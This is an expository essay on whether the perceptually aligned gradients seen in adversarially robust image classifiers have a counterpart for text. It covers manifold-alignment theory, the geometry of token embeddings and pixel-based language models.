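# Whether Perceptually Aligned Gradients Have a Meaningful Analogue for Text

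## What perceptually aligned gradients are and how a language model takes in text

Perceptually aligned gradients are a property of some image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". The gradient, which is routine to calculate, is the small change to a picture's pixels that would raise the score of a chosen category fastest. For most classifiers, the gradient looks like static when displayed as an image. For classifiers made resistant to deliberate tampering, it often shows something a person can recognise, such as the outline of the object or the markings of the chosen category. Researchers have known of this effect in images since 2018. Whether anything comparable exists for language models is much less settled, because their input is text, which has no pixels to adjust by a small amount.

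### Gradients and adversarial training

A picture reaches a classifier as a list of numbers $x$, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The classifier returns a score $f_c(x)$ for every category $c$. The input gradient is the vector

$$\nabla_x f_c(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

whose entries give the rate at which the score changes as each number in the input changes slightly. The gradient has exactly as many entries as the picture has numbers, so one can lay it out in the same grid and look at it. Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients in which people recognise features of the category in question.

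Many experiments instead use the gradient of the loss $L(x,y;\theta)$, which measures how badly the scores of a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ fit the correct label $y$. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) point out in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that the loss gradient is a linear combination of the gradients of the category scores, so most observations about one should hold for the other.

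Standard training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over a set of labelled examples is low. The resulting networks have a notorious weakness: a perturbation too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. A robust model is one whose output changes little under small, worst-case perturbations of this kind. The usual way to get one is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary objective with

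$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right].$$

For each training picture, the inner maximisation searches a permitted set $\Delta$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. $\Delta$ normally contains every perturbation up to some size $\epsilon$. A common choice for small images is 8/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The search typically takes repeated steps along the loss gradient and moves the perturbation back into $\Delta$ whenever it leaves the set.

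Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. A standard classifier labelled 90.88% of clean pictures correctly, but none under an attack of size 8/255. After adversarial training at that size, the same architecture scored 87.25% on clean pictures and 47.37% under attack.

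### The finding in images

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly studied this drop in accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and their finding about gradients was a by-product. They printed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They only scaled and clipped the values for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

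They then followed the gradient well beyond the size of any perturbation used in training. With a standard network, the picture became noisy, while with a robust network it took on traits of another category, often so strongly that a viewer could mistake it for a member of that category. Their explanation was that people ignore the small perturbations in $\Delta$, so a network trained to ignore them too must rely on features closer to the ones people use. They described the gradient experiments as exploratory.

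Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this observation to generate pictures. For a given category, they drew a blurry random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to real pictures of that category. They then changed its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's score for the category, staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. They used no separate image generator and no added penalty to keep the picture natural. The same procedure filled in missing patches, turned horses into zebras and made photographs out of crude sketches. The classifier used for the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate.

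The two standard measures of picture quality gave conflicting results. On the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the pictures with confidence, the robust classifier scored 259.0 on ImageNet against 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and where lower is better, it did far worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained that the pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, so a score based on classifier confidence will overrate them. The same caution applies to text, where it is also tempting to use another model's approval in place of a human reader's.

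The name comes from this line of work as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, took it up. They asked whether the effect depended on adversarial training in particular, and tested a different route to robustness called randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages the output of an ordinary network over many noisy copies of the input:

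$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right].$$

Kaur and colleagues estimated the gradient of this average from 20 noisy copies at a time and followed it towards a target category. Recognisable features appeared again. More noise made the pictures more coherent. A large $\sigma$ tended to produce a single instance of the target, while a small one scattered fragments of it across the image. Even so, the synthesised pictures often lacked a coherent overall structure. For example, a picture meant to show one solar dish showed several overlapping ones.

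### Three meanings of one name

By 2023 the name covered at least three things, which Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated:

- The gradient highlights the parts of the input that matter to a person and passes over distractors.
- Following the gradient repeatedly generates features of the chosen category.
- Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input look visually sharper than the raw gradients of a standard model.

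Kaur and colleagues used the name for generation. Ganz, Kawar and Elad later used it for highlighting, and found that training classifiers to have aligned gradients made them more robust. The two uses need different tests. Highlighting can be checked by looking at a single gradient at a real input. Generation depends on hundreds of successive gradients, most of them taken at inputs that are not real photographs, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second. Sharpness under averaging is closer to a method for getting a better-looking gradient than to a separate standard for judging one.

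Srinivas and colleagues also tried to measure alignment instead of judging it by eye. They compared each classifier's gradient with the gradient of log-probability computed from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using a similarity measure that earlier work had found to match human judgements. Alignment rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell, along with accuracy, as training increased robustness further. They attribute the peak to models being less sensitive to perturbations that lead away from natural images than to those that lead from one natural image towards another. Aggarwal and colleagues found recognisable gradients in a network trained only against perturbations of 1/255. The network classified only 4.53% of pictures correctly under an attack of 8/255, so a little adversarial training is evidently enough to produce such gradients, even without strong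 robustness.

A recognisable gradient may still be an inaccurate account of how the network reaches its answer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier visualisation methods that produced crisp images by partly reconstructing the input, with little connection to the network's decision. To test gradients, they used them to rank pixels by importance, blanked out the highest-ranked pixels, retrained a network on the altered pictures and measured how much accuracy it lost. A good ranking should lead to a large loss. They also blanked out the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case the loss should be small. Stronger adversarial training mostly improved the results on both tests, with one exception among the combinations of norm and method they tried, but it mostly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. In images, then, legibility and faithfulness seem to improve together, but this is an empirical finding that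 is not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of input.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Engineers still rely on perceptually aligned gradients in image models. The method in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) steers an image generator with the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to define distances between images, on the grounds that the networks' gradients follow directions meaningful to people.

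*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial proof of why the gradients look cleaner. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with an objective closely related to adversarial training, and identical to it for certain losses. As the data and the network grow and the permitted perturbation shrinks at suitable rates, the trained network approaches a best-possible classifier that also keeps a penalty on its gradients small. When the attacks limit the change in each pixel separately, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Such penalties are known to drive many entries to zero, which makes the gradient look tidier. But a sparse gradient need not be recognisable, since a dozen isolated pixels would depict nothing. The theorem therefore explains the lack of static better than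 it explains why recognisable features such as a muzzle appear.

Recent work has weakened the case that adversarially trained classifiers can generate images. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, treat these classifiers as lacking generative ability compared with models trained to represent the distribution of images as well as the labels. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) took 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers of varying robustness, started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient of a category's log-probability until the classifier gave that category a probability above 0.9. In almost every case the result still looked like noise. A network that withstood attack on 43% of test pictures produced nothing recognisable in any category. The best network they illustrate, which withstood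 attack on 71%, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

Their explanation is that a network confidently assigns a very wide range of images to each category. For a standard classifier, the images assigned to one category vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 independent directions, by one estimate, whereas real photographs of that category vary in roughly 10. For the most robust networks, the first figure is about 250. Nearly any starting point therefore has a confidently labelled image close by, and following the gradient leads there long before it produces anything resembling a horse. Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry images that already had the average colours and layout of the target category, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

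*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures on which two of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two proposed categories. On the pictures designed to test it, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance level, although the majority view of other participants predicted the same choices at least 85% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The search for the pictures used no gradients, so the experiment doesn't test gradient alignment directly. But it counts against the common inference that a classifier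 whose gradients look like dogs must also agree with people about which images show dogs.

### From a string to an embedding

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols in the model's fixed vocabulary. It might split "The film was dreadful" into "The", "film", "was", "dread" and "ful". Each token has a number, which is its place in the vocabulary list.

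That number serves only to look something up. Write $V$ for the size of the vocabulary. The token at position $i$ corresponds to a one-hot vector $u_i$, which has $V$ entries, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the chosen token. The model also holds an embedding matrix $E$ with $V$ rows, one per token, and each row is a list of $d$ numbers learned in training. Multiplying picks out the right row:

$$e_i=E^\top u_i.$$

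The vector $e_i$ is the token's embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, $V$ is 50,257 and $d$ is 768. The network combines the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ with information about their order and computes an output. All computation from the embeddings onward is arithmetic on continuous quantities, much as in an image classifier.

Computing a gradient also requires choosing a single number $F$ from that output. For a film review classifier, $F$ could be the score for "positive". For a language model that assigns a probability to every possible next token, $F$ could be the log-probability of a particular continuation.

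Because $F$ depends smoothly on the embeddings, apart from occasional kinks that cause no trouble in practice, the gradient $\partial F/\partial e_i$ exists. It has 768 entries in the GPT-2 example. The chain rule carries it back one step further:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}=E\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}.$$

This second vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for token $v$ is the dot product of $v$'s embedding with the gradient at the embedding. Subtracting the current token's entry from $v$'s gives a linear estimate of how $F$ would change if $v$ replaced the current token. The 50,257 entries contain no more information about the rest of the network than the gradient's 768 entries do, because the embedding matrix only re-expresses the gradient in terms of tokens. The entries also depend on the embedding matrix itself, so a token with an unusually long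 embedding vector can get a large entry for that reason alone.

The chain rule stops there because no derivative exists with respect to the token itself. The lookup is defined for token 4,107 and token 4,108 but not for anything in between, and the order of the vocabulary is arbitrary. One could shuffle the vocabulary, reorder the rows of $E$ to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

Image files are also discrete, since each stored pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. But those values have a meaningful order and are closely spaced, so rounding to the nearest valid image after a small step along the gradient changes very little. In text, a small step from a one-hot vector gives a mixture such as nine tenths "dread" and one tenth "splend". The network can process that mixture, but no string corresponds to it.

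Whether text has an analogue therefore depends on two questions, which match the highlighting and generating senses of the term. The first is whether a person can read the gradient. The 768 numbers at an embedding have no visible form, so in practice the test is whether the tokens with the largest gradient entries at the one-hot vector make sense. In the review above, with $F$ as the score for "positive", a legible gradient would favour words of praise in place of "dreadful", rather than stray fragments and punctuation. The second is whether following the gradient, with some rule for getting back to real tokens, produces text that a reader would recognise as a favourable review. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make it highly probable. If they are right, a search guided only by the gradient would be far more likely to find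 gibberish than English.

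## Theoretical arguments that the image result does not carry over to tokens

The most developed explanation of why robust image classifiers have recognisable gradients is geometric. On this account, natural images lie near a smooth surface inside the much larger space of possible pixel arrays, and a robust classifier's gradient is recognisable because it runs along this surface instead of away from it. A vocabulary of tokens is a list of separate points with no obvious surface to run along, so the explanation does not seem to apply to text. A defender of the analogy can reply that tokens might still be samples from a smooth surface, as photographs are, and statistical tests can check whether they are. A second objection, which does not depend on geometry, is that people already understand most tokens, whereas a single pixel means nothing, so a readable gradient over tokens would be a less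 impressive finding.

### Why a gradient might follow the data

Srinivas and colleagues start from the data manifold, the smooth, lower-dimensional surface near which natural inputs supposedly lie. At any picture $x$, the surface has a tangent space, the set of directions one can take from $x$ without immediately leaving the surface. The tangent space at a point on a globe is the flat plane that touches the globe there. For a photograph of a dog, a step in the tangent space might turn the head slightly or dim the light, while a step at right angles to it adds something like static. Srinivas and colleagues estimated these spaces for CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. They set the dimension of the tangent spaces at 128, compared with 3,072 for the full pixel space.

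Let $P_x$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the tangent space at $x$. If $\eta$ is random noise, then $\eta_{\text{off}}=(I-P_x)\,\eta$ is the part of it that leaves the surface. A model $f$ is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho_1$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\eta_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\eta)-f(x))^2\right]}\le\rho_1,$$

so that little of its response to noise comes from the part that leaves the surface. Its gradient is on-manifold aligned to degree $\rho_2$ if

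$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-P_x\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2}\le\rho_2.$$

The left-hand side is a misalignment ratio, which is 0 when the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 1 when it is perpendicular to that space. A gradient with a tangent component of length 3 and a perpendicular component of length 1 has a ratio of 1/10. On CIFAR-10, a gradient in a random direction would have a ratio of about $1-128/3072$, or 0.96.

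Their main theorem states that the two properties are equivalent, with $\rho_1=\rho_2$, as normally distributed noise becomes very small. The proof uses the fact that, for small noise, the change in output is approximately the dot product $\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\eta$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average square of that product is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$. For the off-surface part of the noise, the average is $\sigma^2\lVert(I-P_x)\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the misalignment ratio. With larger noise, the result also requires the surface to be fairly flat, since a long step off a curved surface can land on another part of it.

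The theorem restates one property as another and does not explain why training produces either. Srinivas and colleagues admit that they cannot rigorously prove why it does, but they give two arguments. The first concerns training that penalises large gradients. Despite the penalty, the network must still respond to changes along the surface, because the categories differ there. Away from the surface, there are no examples to classify, so the network can flatten its response without losing accuracy. The second argument, which matters for text, concerns linear models.

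Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the first argument. As they strengthened the training, the networks first became less sensitive to off-surface noise while their sensitivity to on-surface noise stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-surface sensitivity fell too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish three regimes:

- Weakly robust networks are accurate but still respond strongly to off-surface noise.
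- "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and respond mainly to changes along the surface. Their gradients are the recognisable ones.
- Excessively robust networks have stopped responding to changes that matter, so they lose both accuracy and recognisable gradients.

Kim and colleagues had found related evidence in 2019. They used an image generator to project adversarially perturbed pictures onto an estimated surface and measured how far each picture moved. Pictures perturbed using adversarially trained networks were closer to the surface than those perturbed using standard networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conjectured that standard training tilts the boundary between categories along directions in which real pictures hardly vary, so the shortest route across the boundary leaves the surface, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.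 They tested this conjecture only on a two-dimensional toy problem.

Lying on the surface is not enough to make a gradient recognisable as a dog, since it could equally show the grass behind the dog. To deal with this, Srinivas and colleagues consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives every category its exact probability for each picture. The gradient of its log-probability for category $i$ is

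$$\nabla_x\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=j).$$

If part of the picture, such as the background, follows the same distribution in every category, it contributes the same amount to each gradient on the right. Because the probabilities $p(y=j\mid x)$ add up to 1, these contributions cancel, leaving only the informative part, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They propose that people recognise a gradient exactly when it follows the signal, a hypothesis about perception that no theorem could establish.

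One test of the idea used pictures of handwritten digits with a letter "A" placed above or below as a distractor. Both a standard and an adversarially trained network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the gap was much larger for the adversarially trained one, whose gradients were also recognisable. Not every task can be separated into signal and distractor. For example, if a collection mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, even the background indicates the category.

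### What the definitions give for isolated points

The embeddings of a vocabulary are a finite set of points. Around each one, there is some distance within which no other token lies. Mathematically, such a set is a manifold of dimension zero. Its tangent space at every point contains only the zero vector, because any movement, however small, leaves the set. The projection $P_x$ is therefore the zero matrix, and the whole of any noise vector counts as off-manifold. For a model output $F$ with a non-zero gradient at the embedding $e$, the misalignment ratio becomes

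$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_e F-0\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla_e F\rVert^2}=1.$$

The robustness ratio is also 1, since $\eta_{\text{off}}=\eta$ makes its numerator and denominator identical. This remains true for longer texts, because a sequence of $n$ tokens is still one of a finite number of possible points, $V^n$. The ratio is 1 for a robust model, a fragile one and a network with random weights alike. The theorem still holds, but only trivially, because both sides equal 1.

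A ratio of 1 would be the worst possible result for an image classifier, but for text it arises only because there is no surface, and it is not evidence that the gradient is unreadable. The gradient at "dreadful" could still rank "splendid" above every unrelated word in the vocabulary. The derivation therefore rules out this definition of alignment for text, but text gradients could still be aligned in another sense.

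Counting every weighted mixture of token embeddings as a valid input would fill the gaps between tokens, but the definition would then fail in the opposite way. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, so their mixtures will normally fill a solid region, where a small step in any direction stays inside the set. The projection is then the identity matrix, and the ratio is 0 for every model. The definition can separate good models from bad ones only if the valid inputs form a set with more dimensions than a point and fewer than the whole space.

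Digital photographs are also finite in number, so the same derivation, applied strictly, would give every image classifier a ratio of 1. Researchers ignore this because pixel values are so finely spaced that a smooth surface describes them well. Whether the image result carries over to tokens therefore depends on whether the points are dense enough to be treated as a surface and whether the places between them mean anything, and discreteness alone does not settle either question.

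The result about Bayes optimal classifiers meets a related difficulty. Even for images, the ideal classifier has no defined output away from the surface, where no data exist. Srinivas and colleagues get round this by adding noise to the data so that every point in pixel space has some probability. The same can be done with text. Suppose normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the embeddings $e(s)$ of each string $s$, and let $w_s(x)$ be the probability that a noisy point $x$ came from $s$. The ideal classifier then averages over the strings that $x$ might have been, and differentiating that average gives

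$$\nabla_x\,p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_s w_s(x)\,\bigl(p(y\mid s)-p(y\mid x)\bigr)\,e(s).$$

The gradient points towards the embeddings of strings that are more likely than the local average to have label $y$, and away from those of the others. It is useful only when the noise is large enough to confuse one token with another. It would then look very much like the wanted analogue, since from "dreadful" the gradient for a favourable review would point towards words of praise. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the distance between tokens, the noisy point almost certainly came from one string, so nearly all the weight falls on that string and an ideal classifier's gradient practically vanishes at any real input.

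If adversarial training on embeddings permits only perturbations too small to reach another token, it rewards the model for giving the same output all around each token, which favours small gradients over informative ones. Adversarial training on images can include perturbations that start to turn one plausible picture into another. Because real networks are far from ideal classifiers, this difference is only a reason to expect a weaker effect in text, and an experiment could show otherwise.

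The argument from linear models carries over to text much better. Take a model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, whose gradient is its list of weights $w$. If training penalises large weights, the solution is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a change perpendicular to all of those inputs has no effect on the output. Let $x$ count how often each word occurs in a film review. A word that appears in no training review gets a weight of exactly zero, and a word unrelated to the verdict should get a weight close to zero. Among the remaining words, "splendid" gets a high weight and "dreadful" a low one. The argument requires only that word counts can be added together, not that there are points between words. But it leaves out word order and everything else that distinguishes a language model from a word count.

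### Whether tokens sample a smooth surface

Photographs do not have the problem of isolated points because they are dense samples from a smooth manifold. If token embeddings were also such samples, each token would have a proper tangent space and the definitions above would apply. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether they are.

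Their test relies on how volume grows with radius. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a search doubles the number of points found. On a flat sheet, it quadruples the number, and on a surface of dimension $k$ it multiplies it by $2^k$. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is therefore a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Robinson and colleagues drew this graph around every token. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, the neighbourhood is not a smooth, reasonably flat surface with a single fixed dimension.

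They also tested a weaker assumption, which allows the surface some thickness and is known as a fibre bundle. A narrow strip of paper, for example, looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from far away, so the slope falls as the radius grows. Under this assumption the slope may fall with distance but should never rise, so a significant rise counts against it. Three symbols in GPT-2 illustrate the possible outcomes, though none reached the threshold of 0.001 that Robinson and colleagues set for rejection. The slope stays near 53 around "#", changes at a radius of about 3.9 around "¢", and changes at both 3.8 and 4.0 around "$".

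They applied the test to four openly available models: GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a smooth surface | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle | Median dimension, smaller / larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 / 6 |
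| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 / 5 |

The paper's title is stronger than these counts justify. The rejections make up about 0.1% of each vocabulary, roughly what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance if every neighbourhood were smooth and there were no adjustment for the number of tests. That would be about 50 tokens each in GPT-2 and Pythia, and 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-value for each model accounts for multiple testing, and all four are below one in a million. Seven of the individual tokens they list would still be rejected under the strictest common correction, which divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tokens, and each model has at least one. This is enough to reject the claim that the surface is smooth everywhere, but it gives little reason to think that irregular tokens are common.

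The variation in dimension is better evidence. A connected smooth surface has the same dimension throughout, whereas the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have estimates between 20 and 531 at the smaller radius. But some of the estimates are doubtful. For Llemma, the median at the smaller radius equals the dimension of the entire embedding space. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, noticed that the hundred or so nearest neighbours of the Llemma tokens they plotted were all at the same distance, perhaps because of rounding. The neighbour count therefore jumps by about a hundred at a single radius, which looks like an enormous dimension and probably explains the high median. When they started counting beyond those neighbours, the median fell to about 10. They also found that nearly half of the tokens containing digits in Llemma and Mistral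 were isolated from all others. There are only 44 such tokens in one model and 31 in the other, but the zero-dimensional derivation applies to them even if the rest of the vocabulary lies on a surface.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet concluded that the embeddings form a stratified manifold, which consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions joined together, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. One could still compute the misalignment ratio for most tokens, because every point away from the joins has a tangent space. Choosing the dimension of that space is harder. In GPT-2, a random direction would score about 0.49 if the tangent space has 389 dimensions and about 0.98 if it has 14, so the same gradient could look well or badly aligned depending on the scale at which one measures the dimension. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and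 Kushner, 2025) describes two distinct dimensions as typical of the tokens in a model with a vocabulary of 32,016, so this choice would arise for almost every token.

There is also some evidence that tokens close together in this space have related meanings. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that tokens in low-dimensional neighbourhoods often belong to clusters with a common meaning, while those in high-dimensional neighbourhoods do not. The geometry around each token was similar across language models. A gradient that followed such a cluster might well be readable, even if the vocabulary as a whole does not lie on a smooth surface.

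The 99.9% of tokens that passed this test do not necessarily lie on smooth patches, because the test may have lacked the data to detect irregularities. A rejection is also ambiguous, because it can mean a true irregularity, such as a sharp point, or a smooth surface that bends very tightly. Telling these apart requires knowing how tightly the surface bends, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

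The test also covers only single tokens, whereas a language model reads them in sequence. Robinson and colleagues address the objection that context smooths out the irregularities by arguing that if the set of single tokens is not a manifold, the set of sequences cannot be one at every length. The lemma behind this argument does not hold for all spaces. The dogbone space, which R. H. Bing constructed in the 1950s, is not a manifold, but its product with a line is. However, the irregularities that matter here are changes of dimension, and these do carry over to sequences. A second theorem gives conditions under which almost any transformer, the type of network behind current language models, would preserve the irregularities in its output. Mistral and Pythia meet the conditions on either estimate of dimension, while GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only on the lower one. "Almost any" has a technical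 meaning, though, and training could still produce an exception.

These theorems concern all possible sequences of tokens, most of which are gibberish. The data manifold for images consists of natural pictures, and its counterpart would be natural text. A test on the embedding matrix cannot show whether natural text lies near a smooth surface, perhaps in the later layers of a network. Even a smooth surface would not be enough by itself for the image result to carry over, because a reader could not judge the points between tokens, however sensibly a model might respond to them.

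### Tokens are already meaningful

Apart from geometry, pixels and tokens differ in whether a single one means anything to a person. The brightness of one pixel conveys nothing about dogs, so when a gradient shows a muzzle, the recognisable pattern across thousands of pixels very likely comes from what the classifier learned. A token such as "dreadful" already has a meaning, which comes from English usage and the tokeniser rather than from the classifier.

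Input values also mean different things in images and text. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that a pixel with value 0 is black, which is information about the picture, while a 0 in a one-hot vector only means that the word is some other word. Its method therefore ignores the gradient at the zeros and keeps a single score for the word that is present. Taking the gradient at the embedding instead gives a separate score for every embedding dimension. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) combines these into one score per word by multiplying each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and adding up the results. An image gradient can be viewed without this step, whereas what a reader sees for text depends partly on how the scores were combined.

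Legible results are therefore easy to get in text. Any vector in the embedding space, even a random one, ranks the vocabulary, and the top of the ranking will usually contain some real words, which may share a theme. Each token's score is the dot product of the vector with that token's embedding, so tokens with similar embeddings receive similar scores. If a random vector happens to point towards one of the clusters that Lee et al. describe, the list will look coherent even though the rest of the network had no part in producing it. A fair test would have to compare the model's gradient with random directions in the same embedding space, and check whether the words suit the category as well as whether they make sense together.

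The contrast between standard and robust models could also be smaller for text than for images. Recognisable features in the gradients of robust image models were remarkable because the gradients of standard ones look like noise. The word-count classifier described earlier, however, would give high weights to "splendid" and "superb" without adversarial training. If standard gradients over tokens are already fairly readable, robustness can improve them less.

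However, many tokens are not units that people defined. Tokenisers build their vocabularies largely from how often strings occur, and cut rarer words into pieces. Robinson and colleagues' list of irregular tokens includes "aunder", "rodu", "uddled" and "olutely". A gradient that ranked such fragments highly would be as hard to read as stray pixels, even if each fragment would complete a sensible word in context. The size of this problem varies, and whole words are common too. Robinson and colleagues describe the irregular tokens in Pythia as almost all fragments or meaningless strings, but their list also includes "psychotic", "Hebrew" and "chairman".

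A token's meaning also depends on its neighbours. Robinson and colleagues point out that "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and that "aunder" can be part of "launder" in the sense of washing clothes or of hiding the source of money. To raise the "positive" score of "not a dreadful film", a model should probably keep both "not" and "dreadful". A gradient that handled such cases correctly would reflect information that the tokeniser could not have supplied, because no list of word meanings contains it. Testing whether the suggested replacements change in the right way when the surrounding words change is therefore probably the best answer to the objection that legible gradients are easy to produce.

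### Models that read bytes or pictures of text

Some language models read characters or bytes instead of word-sized tokens. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and each has one of 256 possible values. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz et al., 2022) explains that this makes the vocabulary small but the sequences much longer. A byte usually means as little as a pixel does, so if a gradient over bytes produced a readable word, the model would have had to assemble it.

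Bytes therefore avoid the objection about ready-made meaning, but they are just as discrete as tokens. Computers store "e" as 101 and "f" as 102, but the two letters are no closer in meaning than any other pair, and no byte lies between them. Spelling adds another difficulty. "Dreadful" and "splendid" both have eight letters, so one can be turned into the other by substituting letters, but the gradient estimates the effect of changing each letter while the others stay the same. Changing only the first letter gives "sreadful", which is no more positive. The letters have to change together, and a separate score for each position gives little guidance on how to do that.

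Rust and colleagues went further and removed the vocabulary. Their model, PIXEL, draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 wide, divided into 529 square patches. They trained it to reconstruct the missing pixels in strips with a quarter of the patches hidden. A continuous calculation, rather than a table lookup, turns each patch into a vector. Every pixel therefore has its own gradient entry, and one can display the whole gradient on top of the text, as with a photograph. PIXEL thus removes the obstacle of discreteness, at least on the input side.

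PIXEL understands English somewhat less well than BERT, a token-based model from Google with similar training data, averaging 74.1 against BERT's 80.0 on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. But when Rust and colleagues replaced letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets, PIXEL still identified parts of speech with more than 92% accuracy, while BERT fell to 38%. They had included such replacements in the final stage of training, and they note that PIXEL can struggle with an unfamiliar font. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) presents a later model that combines visual input with ordinary next-token prediction and is also robust to such noise. In images, however, recognisable gradients came from training for robustness to worst-case pixel changes, which is different from tolerance of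 look-alike letters.

Rust and colleagues also published heat maps of the patches that mattered most when PIXEL classified whether one sentence contradicted or followed from another. The maps were about as clear with 80% look-alike replacement as with none. They are relevant to the highlighting sense of alignment because they show which text influenced the answer, but they do not show what different text there would have strengthened it.

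Pictures of text do not always allow small steps either. *PIXAR* (2024), which describes a model that generates text as pixels, converts every pixel to pure black or white in most of its experiments. That makes the valid inputs discrete again, though on a much finer scale than words.

A pixel gradient computed for a robust model of this kind might show the shapes of letters or something about meaning, and one could appear without the other. In *Pixology*, Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on PIXEL's internal representations to find out what information each layer contained. The lower layers held mostly visual features, while grammar and meaning emerged gradually in the higher ones. They caution that the model does not necessarily use the information present in a layer. A word such as "cool" can also produce different patches on its own than in a sentence, and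 from one sentence to the next, because the patch boundaries fall in different places. Tatariya and colleagues conclude that pixel-based models must learn the discrete units that token-based models receive at the start. The problem of discreteness may therefore only move from the input into the network.

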